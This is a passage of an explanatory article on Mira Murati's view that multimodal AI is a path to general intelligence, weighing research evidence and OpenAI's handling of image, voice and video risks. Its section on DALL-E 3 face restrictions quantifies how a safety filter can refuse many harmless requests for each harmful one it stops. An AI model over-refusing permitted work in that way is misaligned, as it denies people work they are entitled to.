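# Mira Murati on multimodality as the path toward more general AI

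## Mira Murati's work and how multimodal models are built

Mira Murati is an Albanian-born engineer who was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2022 to 2024. She now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. For several years she has argued that AI will need more than text to become general. A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio or video, and a multimodal model handles more than one. "General" here refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

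Murati joined the carmaker Tesla in 2013 and worked on its Model X while the company was releasing early versions of Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. Her interest in AI dates from then, according to Fast Company Middle East's early 2023 profile, *How OpenAI CTO Mira Murati became one of tech’s most influential innovators*. In 2016 she became vice president of product and engineering at Leap Motion, which wanted to replace the keyboard and mouse with hand gestures. She hoped to make using a computer "as intuitive as playing with a ball", but the technology came too early for that. It relied on a virtual-reality headset, and she found that even a small inaccuracy could make the wearer feel sick. Murati therefore worked on how people get information into and out of computers before she worked on language models.

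Murati joined OpenAI in June 2018 to run applied AI and partnerships, and took on research and product as well in 2020. She became chief technology officer in May 2022 and led the teams working on ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora, according to Smith (2025) in *Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame*. She left in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. That autumn the company released its first product, Tinker, which lets developers adjust existing open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters others may download and change. The company's own multimodal models followed in 2026.

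### Two claims that need different evidence

Murati often makes two claims together. The first is that a model needs several modalities to understand the world well enough for general intelligence. The second is that several modalities let people and AI exchange more information, more naturally. She made both within a few sentences in her interview with Robison and Lev-Ram (2023) in *Who is Mira Murati?*, moving from a model's need for "a robust concept of the world" to the pleasure of simply talking to ChatGPT.

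Her "concept of the world" is close to what researchers call a world model, a model's internal representation of how the world is and behaves. To test whether extra modalities improve it, researchers could train two models of the same size with the same computing budget, one on text alone and the other on text, images and sound. They could then ask both models text-only questions that the extra data should help answer, such as what happens to the coffee when somebody turns a full cup upside down. To test the claim about communication, they would need to observe people using the system and measure how long they wait for an answer, how often it interrupts them, and whether they finish a task with fewer misunderstandings than they would by typing.

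Either claim could be true without the other. A better microphone and faster transcription software would make conversation easier without adding to what the language model has learned. A model trained on a billion photographs might learn more about cups but still answer only in typed text.

In her farewell note to her OpenAI colleagues, which Smith quotes, Murati wrote that the company's releases of speech-to-speech and o1 marked "a new era in interaction and intelligence". If the two pairs are read in order, she linked the voice technology with interaction, and o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length in text before answering, with intelligence. She may have chosen that order only for its rhythm, but someone who held the understanding claim strongly might have linked voice with both.

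### How one network takes in text, pictures and sound

Most current multimodal models use the transformer, a neural-network design that works on a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long. The transformer has no separate machinery for words or pictures, so engineers have to convert every kind of input into vectors of the same length.

To process text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. The numbers in the table start out random, and training adjusts them.

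An image has no words to look up, so the program cuts it into square patches. *Interaction Models*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in May 2026, uses patches of 40 by 40 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each patch contains 40 × 40 × 3 = 4,800 numbers. A small network converts these numbers into one vector of the standard length. A picture of 400 by 400 pixels becomes a sequence of 100 vectors, and a video becomes a series of such sequences.

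Sound goes through a similar conversion. The program splits the recording into short segments and measures how much energy each segment has in each frequency band. Those measurements become a vector.

The transformer then processes all the vectors together, using an operation called attention. It computes three new vectors from each one: a query, a key and a value. For any two positions *i* and *j* in the sequence, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the more *j*'s value contributes to the updated vector at *i*. The weight on *j*'s value is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. This arithmetic doesn't depend on where a vector came from, so the position that holds the word "cup" can draw on an image patch as easily as on the word before it. After many rounds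 of this, an output layer turns the final vectors into a prediction, such as the next piece of text or the next stretch of sound.

A natively multimodal model is a single network trained on several modalities together, rather than a chain of separate models. In practice this is a matter of degree. Many multimodal models still use a large encoder, a separately trained network that processes sound or images before the transformer does. Thinking Machines Lab kept this preprocessing small in its interaction model, the company's name for a model that takes in audio, video and text continuously while it responds. It trained the small input converters from scratch along with the transformer, so that training could adjust every part at once based on errors in the final output.

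### How training links the word "cup" to pictures of cups

The network learns to connect words with image patches through prediction. Before training, even though words and patches share one sequence, the vector for "cup" has no more to do with a picture of a cup than with a picture of a horse. Suppose the training data contain a photograph followed by the caption "a blue cup on a table". When the network predicts the word after "a blue", the text alone leaves thousands of possibilities, and the patches showing a rim and a handle narrow them down. Training strengthens the internal weights that used those patches. Over many millions of captioned pictures, patches that look like cups come to raise the probability of the word "cup".

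OpenAI published two early demonstrations in January 2021. CLIP consisted of two networks, one that turned an image into a vector and one that did the same for a caption. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. At each step the program took a batch of *N* pairs and computed a similarity score *s* for every combination of image and caption. It then treated the scores as a multiple-choice test. The probability that caption *j* belongs to image *i* was

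exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ / τ),

where τ is a number that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Training raised the probability of the true caption for each image, and of the true image for each caption. With the batch size OpenAI used, 32,768 pairs, every step compared more than a billion combinations. The finished system could sort pictures into categories for which nobody had given it labelled examples: one wrote "a photo of a cup", "a photo of a bowl" and so on, and picked the sentence whose vector lay closest to the image's.

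Unlike CLIP, which could only score matches between images and text, the first DALL-E could produce pictures. It used the single-sequence method and was a transformer with 12 billion parameters. Each training example was a caption of up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens, which formed a 32 by 32 grid and were drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 visual codes. OpenAI trained the network to predict each token in the sequence from the ones before it. When a user supplied only a caption, the network continued it with image tokens, and a separate decoder turned those into pixels.

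Both systems linked words to appearances, but the claim about understanding requires more than that. A network can match captions to photographs very well by learning what cups look like, without representing that a cup holds liquid and spills it when tipped. Whether training on more modalities yields that knowledge is an empirical question, which the link between words and appearances does not settle.

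### ChatGPT's voice before and after GPT-4o

ChatGPT's voice feature is the clearest example of the difference between joining models together and training one model on everything. During her 2023 interview with Robison and Lev-Ram, Murati used her phone to ask ChatGPT aloud to tell her "something interesting", and it replied that honey never spoils. That version of the feature was a pipeline of three separate models, each working on the output of the one before. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes these models, and her request would have passed through them as follows.

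1. A speech-to-text model converted the recording into a transcript. The words got through. Her tone of voice did not, so a bored request and a delighted one produced the same line of text. Sounds in the room disappeared too. Had one of the journalists chimed in, the language model would have had no voices to tell apart, only words.
2. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 took the transcript and wrote a reply. This was the capable part of the system, and it worked from the transcript alone, so nothing lost in the first step could affect the answer. Its reply was plain text as well, and it could not laugh or sing.
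3. A text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. It had the sentence about honey but neither Murati's recording nor anything from inside the language model beyond the finished words. If the reply called for amusement or sympathy, the wording was the only clue to it.

The models also ran one after another, so their delays added up. OpenAI put the average delay before a spoken answer at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Murati named the same three stages, and the delay they caused, when she presented the replacement.

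OpenAI announced the replacement, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. The company trained one network on text, images and audio together, so the same network takes in a spoken question and produces the spoken answer. Its input includes tone, other speakers and background noise, and it can produce laughter. OpenAI reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds and a minimum of 232, which it compared to human response times in conversation. On average, GPT-4o responded about 17 times faster than the GPT-4 pipeline.

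Removing the hand-overs cannot account for all of that speed-up. The two versions of the old pipeline differed by 2.6 seconds. If they used the same transcription and speech models, the bigger and slower language model added nearly half of GPT-4's 5.4 seconds. GPT-4o was also a fast model, and OpenAI said developers would find it twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, its previous flagship. The best comparison would be to time the old three-part pipeline with GPT-4o handling only the text, but OpenAI's announcement has no such figure. The case for the native design is stronger on information than on speed, because a faster pipeline would still have lost the tone of voice in transcription.

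The launch offered much less evidence about the understanding claim than about the communication claim. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and did better on vision, audio and other languages. English text scores might have risen too if training on sound had greatly deepened the model's understanding of the world, but the comparison is weak evidence either way. GPT-4 Turbo already accepted images, so it was not a text-only baseline, and OpenAI did not disclose the size or training data of either model.

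OpenAI first released GPT-4o with text and image input and text output, and planned to add audio over the weeks and months after the announcement, starting with small groups. The company calls this approach iterative deployment. It releases a system to gradually larger groups and corrects it based on what it learns from their use. More than 70 outside experts also took part in red-teaming, in which testers try, before a system's release, to make it cause harm.

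The single network could not begin until a tiny separate model, the turn detector, decided that the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that an early guess cuts the speaker off and a late one makes the reply feel sluggish. Because the detector relied on silence, it could treat a pause for thought as the end of a turn, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges about the voice mode built on this design. The average response time of 320 milliseconds does not measure how often the reply came at the wrong moment.

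Newer real-time models have since replaced GPT-4o. Those current in December 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Live. GPT-Live-1.1 has been in ChatGPT's paid tiers since 15 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December with a stated 0.39 seconds to first sound, as McNeal (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*. The GPT-Live models listen and speak at the same time, so they need no turn detector. They also pass harder questions to a second, larger model in the background, which brings back a hand-over between models, now between the conversation and the deeper reasoning.

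## 2021 to 2024: the argument that general AI needs more than text

Well before ChatGPT could speak, Murati was arguing that AI needs more than text. OpenAI presented CLIP and the first DALL-E in January 2021, and she credited the two systems with "a richer understanding of the world", as Time's *OpenAI* quoted her. Over the next two years she developed this remark about two models into an argument about AGI.

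### Her statements from 2022 to 2024

The phrase "a robust concept of the world" appears in Greylock's *AI's Human Factor* (2022), a conversation between Murati, the investor Reid Hoffman and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. They spoke at the venture-capital firm's summit that August, a few months after OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2. Murati said OpenAI wanted general systems that think of the world much as people do. In her example, whether a system sees an avocado or reads the word, "the concept that gets triggered is exactly the same".

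*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit in OpenAI's CLIP model that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". This overlap between words and pictures also caused mistakes. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Murati first linked multimodality to AGI in a spring 2023 interview with the Associated Press, carried in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*. GPT-4 had just come out, and Kahn (2023) noted in Fortune that it accepted images but answered only in text. Asked whether there was a path from such products to AGI, Murati named two lines of work. Developers could give systems a robust understanding of the world, she said, noting that "our world is not only made of text", and they could make the systems larger so that they became more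 general.

That July she appeared on Behind the Tech (2023), a podcast hosted by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The episode summary covers her curiosity about science and OpenAI's approach to deployment but does not mention modalities.

Murati put the argument more mildly in an August 2023 talk with Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which released it that September as *AI Revolution* (2023). According to a16z's transcript, she said that models already had a "great representation of the world in text" and that images and video would give them "a more comprehensive sense of the world around us". She wanted all of these in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, but she didn't call them necessary. When Casado asked whether scaling would continue to work, she said that AGI would probably take other breakthroughs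 as well, and she didn't name multimodality as one.

The word "need" comes from Murati's October 2023 interview with Robison and Lev-Ram. After describing OpenAI's goal of reaching AGI and making it beneficial, she began her next sentence with "To do that" and said that "you need these models to have a robust concept of the world". She then listed text, images, voice and "different modalities". This is her clearest statement of the understanding claim, and any claim that she considers multimodality *necessary* for AGI has to rest mainly on it. Even here, she says that models need the robust concept, and she lists the modalities as the forms it should take.

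By the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, her emphasis had moved to ease of use. A month later she told the journalist Kara Swisher on stage that the model was special because people could now interact with it "very seamlessly and naturally" (On with Kara Swisher, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears*, 2024). She also said that intelligence emerges when developers feed a system huge quantities of data and it finds patterns. Her examples were writing, coding, basic mathematics and summarising, all of which a model can learn from text. GPT-4o was the first OpenAI model trained on text, images and sound together, but she did not say that it understood the world better.

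### The argument step by step

Murati never laid the claim out formally. A version that would support the word "need" runs as follows.

1. An AI that can do most intellectual work needs a model of the world about as rich as a person's.
2. People build theirs from sight and sound as well as from language.
3. Text leaves out part of what such a model must contain, or conveys it so slowly that no realistic amount of text would be enough.
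4. Images, audio and video supply the missing part, and a network trained on them draws on it in its general reasoning, even when a question arrives as text.

Together, these premises would imply that general AI needs several modalities. Murati more or less stated the first two. She didn't state the ones about the shortcomings of text and the transfer to general reasoning, and the conclusion doesn't follow without them. For example, a model may learn from text the same facts about cups that a person learns by handling them. Her milder a16z version assumes only that pictures add something useful, and concludes that multimodal models will be better. This leaves open whether a text-only model could become general.

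The premise that general AI needs a humanlike picture of the world is also open to doubt, because much of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of AGI depends little on one. A tax adviser, for example, rarely needs to know what an avocado looks like. Surgeons and plumbers do need to see, which is a reason to give a system a camera, but the camera could be useful without making the system any better at tax law.

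The words "To do that" in the Fortune interview are also ambiguous, because they could refer to either half of the previous sentence. If Murati meant reaching AGI, she was making a prediction about capability, and a text-only system that could do most intellectual work would refute it.

Murati may instead have meant making AGI go well. In that case, such a system would not be a counterexample, since her point would be that it was unsafe or less beneficial. Her Associated Press interview offers some support for this reading. She was describing the path to a "safe, reliable, aligned AGI system", and she argued that a model too limited to grasp a high-level goal is hard to align with it. But she credited that grasp to GPT-4's better reasoning and didn't mention its ability to take in images. A model can also understand what people want and not do it. Murati allowed for this when she told Casado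 that pre-training gives a model its understanding and that a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gets it to do as people ask. The safety reading therefore also assumes that understanding leads to good conduct, which she did not argue in her Fortune answer.

The editors cut the interview for brevity and clarity, so they may be partly responsible for the link between the two sentences. The capability reading fits better with what Murati said elsewhere, and it is the only one experiments can test.

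### Sutskever and LeCun on how much text can teach

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worked on the same models and was more cautious about the limits of text. According to the newsletter article *Tell Me a Picture*, he had written around the time of CLIP that people understand concepts through images as well as words. In March 2023 he gave Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, two reasons for adding vision to GPT-4. The first was that a model that can see is more useful, because the world is full of things to look at. The second was that a model learns more about the world from pictures and text than from text alone, though he thought this was less clear-cut than it seemed.

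Sutskever's example was colour. Text-only models can identify red as closer to orange than to blue, even though they have never seen an image. He explained that visual information slowly leaks into text through what people write about what they see, and a model with enough text can pick up much of it. He compared the relation between the two sources to an exchange rate. A model may learn quickly from a picture what would otherwise take a great many sentences, but he would not draw a line between what text can teach and what it can't. If he is right, adding images makes learning more efficient but isn't strictly necessary.

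Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022) that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". They argued that language is a compressed and partial record of what people know, and that much of the rest is nonverbal.

LeCun later added some arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

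16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A large language model in early 2024 had trained on about 10¹³ tokens at roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has received more than fifty times as much data through the eyes alone.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. One moment of a child's view of the kitchen is nearly identical to the next, while people write sentences to tell each other something. Bill Peebles, who headed OpenAI's Sora team, makes the same point about training data in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He thinks video has much lower "intelligence per bit" than text, but there is so much of it that the total is higher. People born blind are also a problem for any argument that rests on eyesight, because they miss most of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes and still develop general intelligence. They do have hearing, touch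 and movement, so their case is evidence against the need for vision, but general intelligence may still require some kind of sensory experience.

LeCun agreed with Murati that text is not enough, but he also thought that models which learn by generating their data piece by piece were the wrong design, and that adding pictures would not fix them. OpenAI's approach was to add pictures to models of this kind.

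### GPT-4's exam scores with and without vision

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has figures that look like a direct test of whether general AI needs more than text. The company gave GPT-4 a range of exams written for people, once with vision and once without.

| Exam | With vision | Without vision |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 60 | 48 |
| AMC 10, its version for younger pupils (out of 150) | 30 | 36 |
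| GRE, quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 |
| GRE, verbal (out of 170) | 169 | 165 |
| SAT, reading and writing (out of 800) | 710 | 710 |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 |

Where vision helped, the most obvious reason is that the model could see the whole question. When a multiple-choice question had a diagram, the run without vision received only a tag with a meaningless file name. Any candidate would do worse at geometry without the figures. The differences are also small. A correct answer in the AMC contests earns six points, so with vision the model gained the equivalent of about two questions on the AMC 12 and lost about one on the AMC 10.

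Exams without pictures are a more direct test of the claim about understanding, because any benefit from vision would have to come from what the model learned in training. The version with vision scored four points higher on the verbal section of the GRE, but the scores were identical on the reading and writing half of the SAT and on the bar exam. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what a four-point difference on one exam means, because the company withheld the model's size, data and training method. It also did not say whether the version without vision had been trained differently or was the same network with the images left out. If it was the same network, the comparison cannot show what a model learns from training with images.

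### Training on images and performance on text

Nvidia researchers reported a clearer gain the following year. In *NVLM*, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained an existing language model further on images and text, then tested it again on text-only mathematics and coding problems. Its average score rose by 4.3 points. But the additional training also included high-quality text and many mathematics problems, and either could have produced the improvement on its own. A fair comparison would have given a second copy of the model the same extra text and no images.

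Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) came closer to a controlled test in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*. They trained small language models with and without accompanying images and measured how well each had learned what words mean. Images helped when text was scarce, but the advantage mostly disappeared once the models had plenty of it. This roughly fits Sutskever's exchange rate and counts against the stronger claim, since the companies that hope to build AGI train on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. However, the models were small, and the study tested only word meanings, not general reasoning.

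Text alone does seem to leave gaps in some kinds of knowledge. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of some 4,400 words with people's, on qualities such as how strongly a word evokes emotion, how much people experience the thing by sight or smell, and which parts of the body they use with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less close on sensory ones, and least close on those involving movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual qualities, but those models were also newer and more capable in general, so images may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the test used only text, and the improvement appeared where one would expect pictures to help. Of the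 studies here, this one best supports the claim about understanding, though only for a narrow kind of understanding.

A different line of research asks whether text and pictures lead models to the same place. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, took about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model that had never seen an image, and counted how many of the ten neighbours the two lists shared:

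alignment = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*V*ᵢ ∩ *L*ᵢ| / 10,

where *N* is the number of pairs, *V*ᵢ is the set of neighbours of picture *i*, and *L*ᵢ the set of neighbours of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it scored. Huh and colleagues suggest that all these models are converging on one representation of the reality behind both kinds of data.

The highest scores were around 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. Chance alone gives about 0.01 with a thousand items, so the overlap is real, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a lasting difference between what words and pictures convey. Their hypothesis only partly supports Murati's argument. Images aren't strictly necessary if text alone leads a model towards the same representation. But if text and images are both evidence about one reality,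 images should help a language model get there sooner, and the paper recommends training on them for that reason. It cites GPT-4's results as evidence, but those results are too weak to support the claim.

More recent experiments have mostly found that training on text helps vision. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different mixtures of text and only then connected them to a vision encoder. Models trained on more code, mathematics and science reasoned better about pictures, so much of what looks like visual reasoning can come from text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text, images and video together, which avoids the problem of starting with a finished language model. They found that visual and language data complemented each other, and that vision needed far more data than language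 did. These findings make a good case for building multimodal models, but they do not show that visual data made the models reason better about text.

### Sora and the laws of physics

Video ought to be the best source for what photographs leave out, such as what happens to the coffee when a cup tips over. *Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI's February 2024 report on Sora, argued that larger video models were a promising path to "general purpose simulators of the physical world".

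Sora divides a video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a short time. In training, a program adds random noise to the blocks and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Every block can exchange information with every other block in the clip, and in the conversation with Sequoia Capital, Peebles credits this for object permanence. For example, a dog that disappears behind a passer-by reappears as the same dog. OpenAI reported that this ability appeared as the models grew, without anyone programming it in. It also reported that Sora did not model breaking glass correctly, and that food did not always change when somebody bit into it.

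Kang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained models of Sora's type on up to three million simple simulated videos of shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. Using a simulator let them check every prediction against the correct answer. The models were nearly perfect within the range of speeds and sizes in the training videos. With new combinations of familiar objects, the models improved as the researchers added variety, and the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67% to 10%. The models failed outside the training range, and neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem.

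The models appeared to copy the closest training example. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball would turn it into a blue square as it moved. It had associated blue with squares, and it gave colour priority over shape. A model that had learned the law of motion should have kept the ball round.

These experiments used small networks and cartoonish videos, and Sora's successors are much better. Peebles gives the example of a basketball player who misses a free throw. Earlier video models bent the ball's path into the hoop because the user had asked for a basket, whereas in Sora 2 the ball usually bounces off the backboard. This is progress, but it doesn't answer Kang and colleagues' objection. The internet is full of videos of basketballs bouncing off backboards, so a model that copied its nearest example would also get this right. A game under the moon's gravity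 would be a better test.

Sora was also a separate model from the ones that answered questions in ChatGPT. Even if it learned to simulate a falling cup well, a language model would gain nothing unless the two shared a network or one used the other's output. Peebles, who heads OpenAI's video research, thinks video alone might be enough for a general simulator of the world, and calls the value of adding modalities beyond video and audio an open question. He also says that language models had to develop internal world models just to predict text, and that these became more robust from GPT-3 to GPT-5. This gives text a good deal more credit than the claim that general AI needs other modalities would suggest.

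### What models could and could not do in November 2026

By late 2026 the leading models had trained on images for years, but they still made errors of visual perception on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and slight variations. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these errors than with text.

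The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 73% partly reflects which weaknesses they looked for. Supporters of the understanding claim can reply that models with such poor vision have not yet learned what they could from pictures. That may be true, but these models became very capable at other work without accurate vision.

An extreme case came in mathematics on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks each step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in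 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Claude accepts images as well as text, so we can't infer from the proof what a model trained on text alone would have managed. The proof does show how far a model can get when both the problem and the answer consist of symbols. When Casado asked Murati in 2023 what AGI meant, she described a system that can do the majority of intellectual work on its own, and much of that work also consists of solving symbolic problems with symbolic answers.

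## 2023 to 2024: her account of the benefits and risks of images, voices and video

Murati usually described the benefits of multimodal AI through small, everyday examples. When Robison and Lev-Ram asked her in October 2023 about good uses for DALL-E 3, which OpenAI was adding to ChatGPT, she imagined a parent making up a story for a child who loves frogs, with the child joining in. She said people at work could prototype ideas much more easily, which would speed up the early rounds of building anything. Voice would let people use the technology "in a way that's very natural".

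Her largest hope was for education. She told Swisher in June 2024 that when one teacher has a class of fifty, everyone gets the same lesson. AI could fit the teaching to each pupil's way of thinking, culture and interests, she said, even in a remote village with electricity and internet access.

Most of these benefits relate to the claim about communication. A program can illustrate a story about a frog without any knowledge of how frogs live. A patient tutor could work entirely in text, although speech would help a child who can't read yet.

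Murati also expected AI to expand people's creativity. Elliott, a Dartmouth student, disputed this in *OpenAI’s Mira Murati has it all wrong* after she spoke at the college in June 2024. Elliott objected to her remark that some creative jobs might go away, but "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place", which she had applied only to jobs whose output was not very good. Elliott replied that this confused how well people do a job with whether the job should exist, and argued that imagination weakens like an unused muscle when a machine does the work. That concern could apply to the frog story if a parent types one line and reads out the result, but a child who decides what the frog does next is still inventing.

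### How OpenAI decided which faces DALL-E 3 could draw

Murati used photorealistic faces as an example when she explained OpenAI's safety process to Robison and Lev-Ram. If a prototype was very good at generating them, red-teamers would try to misuse it and look for harmful bias, and OpenAI would add safeguards based on what they found. DALL-E 3 refused requests for faces that involved what the company defined as sensitive characteristics. After each such change, OpenAI audited the output to check that the change hadn't made the product "completely useless or really frustrating to work with". OpenAI started with strict limits and intended to allow more as it learned.

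The audit matters because a company that counted only harmful pictures could think its filter was working well even if the filter refused many harmless requests. Suppose one in every thousand requests for a picture of a face is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but also refuses 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 harmful ones and refuse 4,995 harmless ones, or more than fifty for each harmful picture it prevents.

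Murati said that loosening the rules over time had "been the trend", and OpenAI continued to do so after she left. In March 2025 it began letting ChatGPT make pictures of public figures, which it had blocked in DALL-E 3. This approach relies on early use to reveal harms, so it works less well for people who never use the product, such as someone whose face appears in a fake and who may not find out which tool made it.

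Murati described to Swisher two tools for identifying the origin of pictures already in circulation. OpenAI had added C2PA metadata to its images, a signed record of each file's origin that travels with the file. It had also given red-teamers access to a classifier that judges whether DALL-E made a picture. The metadata helps an honest publisher show where a picture came from, but a screenshot creates a new file without the record, so a missing record doesn't establish a picture's origin. The classifier doesn't need the metadata, but a forger can avoid detection by using another company's image generator.

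### Voice Engine and the Sky dispute

Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model that OpenAI developed in late 2022, can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, it produces speech by removing random noise, much as Sora does with video. OpenAI announced it in March 2024 but did not release it widely, citing the risks in an election year. Fortune (2024) reported that New Hampshire authorities were then investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and went to thousands of voters.

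OpenAI held back only Voice Engine's ability to clone a voice of the user's choice, so Murati was only partly right when she told Swisher that the company had not released Voice Engine. ChatGPT had used the model to read its replies aloud since September 2023, and that November OpenAI offered it to developers with six preset voices. Willison (2024) was surprised to learn that each voice came from a 15-second sample by a professional actor.

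Swisher asked why anyone would build such a thing, and suggested that people should not make things that belong in an episode of *Black Mirror*, the dystopian television series. Murati called this a "hopeless approach". She said OpenAI could get the technology right, but only by working with governments, civil society and creators. TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) reported that the tool was still in a limited preview a year after its announcement. Several start-ups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced its tool, so withholding it limited OpenAI's own contribution to the risk but could not keep the technology from fraudsters.

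The problem returned in another form with GPT-4o, which can copy a user's voice because the same network both hears and speaks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report published in August 2024, described rare cases in testing in which the model began to speak in a voice like the user's. OpenAI trained the model to keep to its preset voices and added a separate program that ends the conversation if the output doesn't match the chosen voice.

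The best-known dispute over ChatGPT's voice followed the GPT-4o demonstration in May 2024, when many listeners thought that a voice called Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked her to voice ChatGPT and that she had refused. OpenAI withdrew Sky and said the voice belonged to a different actress. No one has shown that Sky was made by cloning.

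Murati told Swisher that she had chosen the voice herself and that Altman approached Johansson only afterward. She said she and Altman "weren't entirely coordinated". If so, OpenAI did not respond to Johansson's refusal by hiring an imitator. Murati's account doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Altman invited the comparison by posting the single word "her" on the day of the launch. The voice, Sky, had been in ChatGPT for about eight months by then. People probably noticed the resemblance because GPT-4o made the voice quick and expressive enough to recall the film Her.

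### Sora, elections and training data

Murati was more cautious about video. She told the Wall Street Journal in March 2024 that misinformation and harmful bias would affect when OpenAI released Sora. On elections, she said the company would not release "anything that we don't feel confident on" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*). Three months later she told Swisher that video was "very visceral" and could stir strong emotions.

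OpenAI released Sora to paying users in December 2024, a month after the US election. Murati had already left the company. The timing was consistent with what she had said about elections, but the cost of running Sora may also have delayed the release. She had told the Journal that it was "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E.

Sora 2 caused more trouble than the original. OpenAI released it in September 2025 with an app in which people could agree to let others put their likeness into videos. The dead could not give or refuse consent, and users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until OpenAI blocked his likeness in October at his estate's request. Murati had described starting with strict limits on DALL-E 3 and then relaxing them, but OpenAI allowed the King videos and added a limit after the harm. In March 2026 it announced that it was shutting Sora down.

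Murati had more difficulty with questions about Sora's training data than with those about elections. She told Joanna Stern of the Journal that OpenAI had used "publicly available data and licensed data". Stern asked whether that included videos from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. "I'm actually not sure about that," Murati replied, and declined to go into details. Off camera, she confirmed that the licensed data included Shutterstock content, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s CTO Won’t Discuss Training Data for AI Video Generator Sora*.

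When Swisher raised the exchange in June, Murati conceded that she had not handled it well. She listed three kinds of data: publicly available material, material OpenAI paid for through deals, and data from users who allowed it. In March she had said she didn't know about YouTube, but this time she declined to name specific sources, saying they were a trade secret. Neither answer settled whether OpenAI had permission, because the owner of a public video may not have agreed to its use in training.

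The issue matters more if Murati is right about multimodality, because a model that has to learn from video how the world behaves needs an enormous amount of it, and most of that video belongs to other people. She told Swisher that OpenAI was building a tool to identify creators' material and was experimenting with ways to pay them. The company planned to have the tool ready by 2025 but missed that date.

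### Her warnings about AI in general

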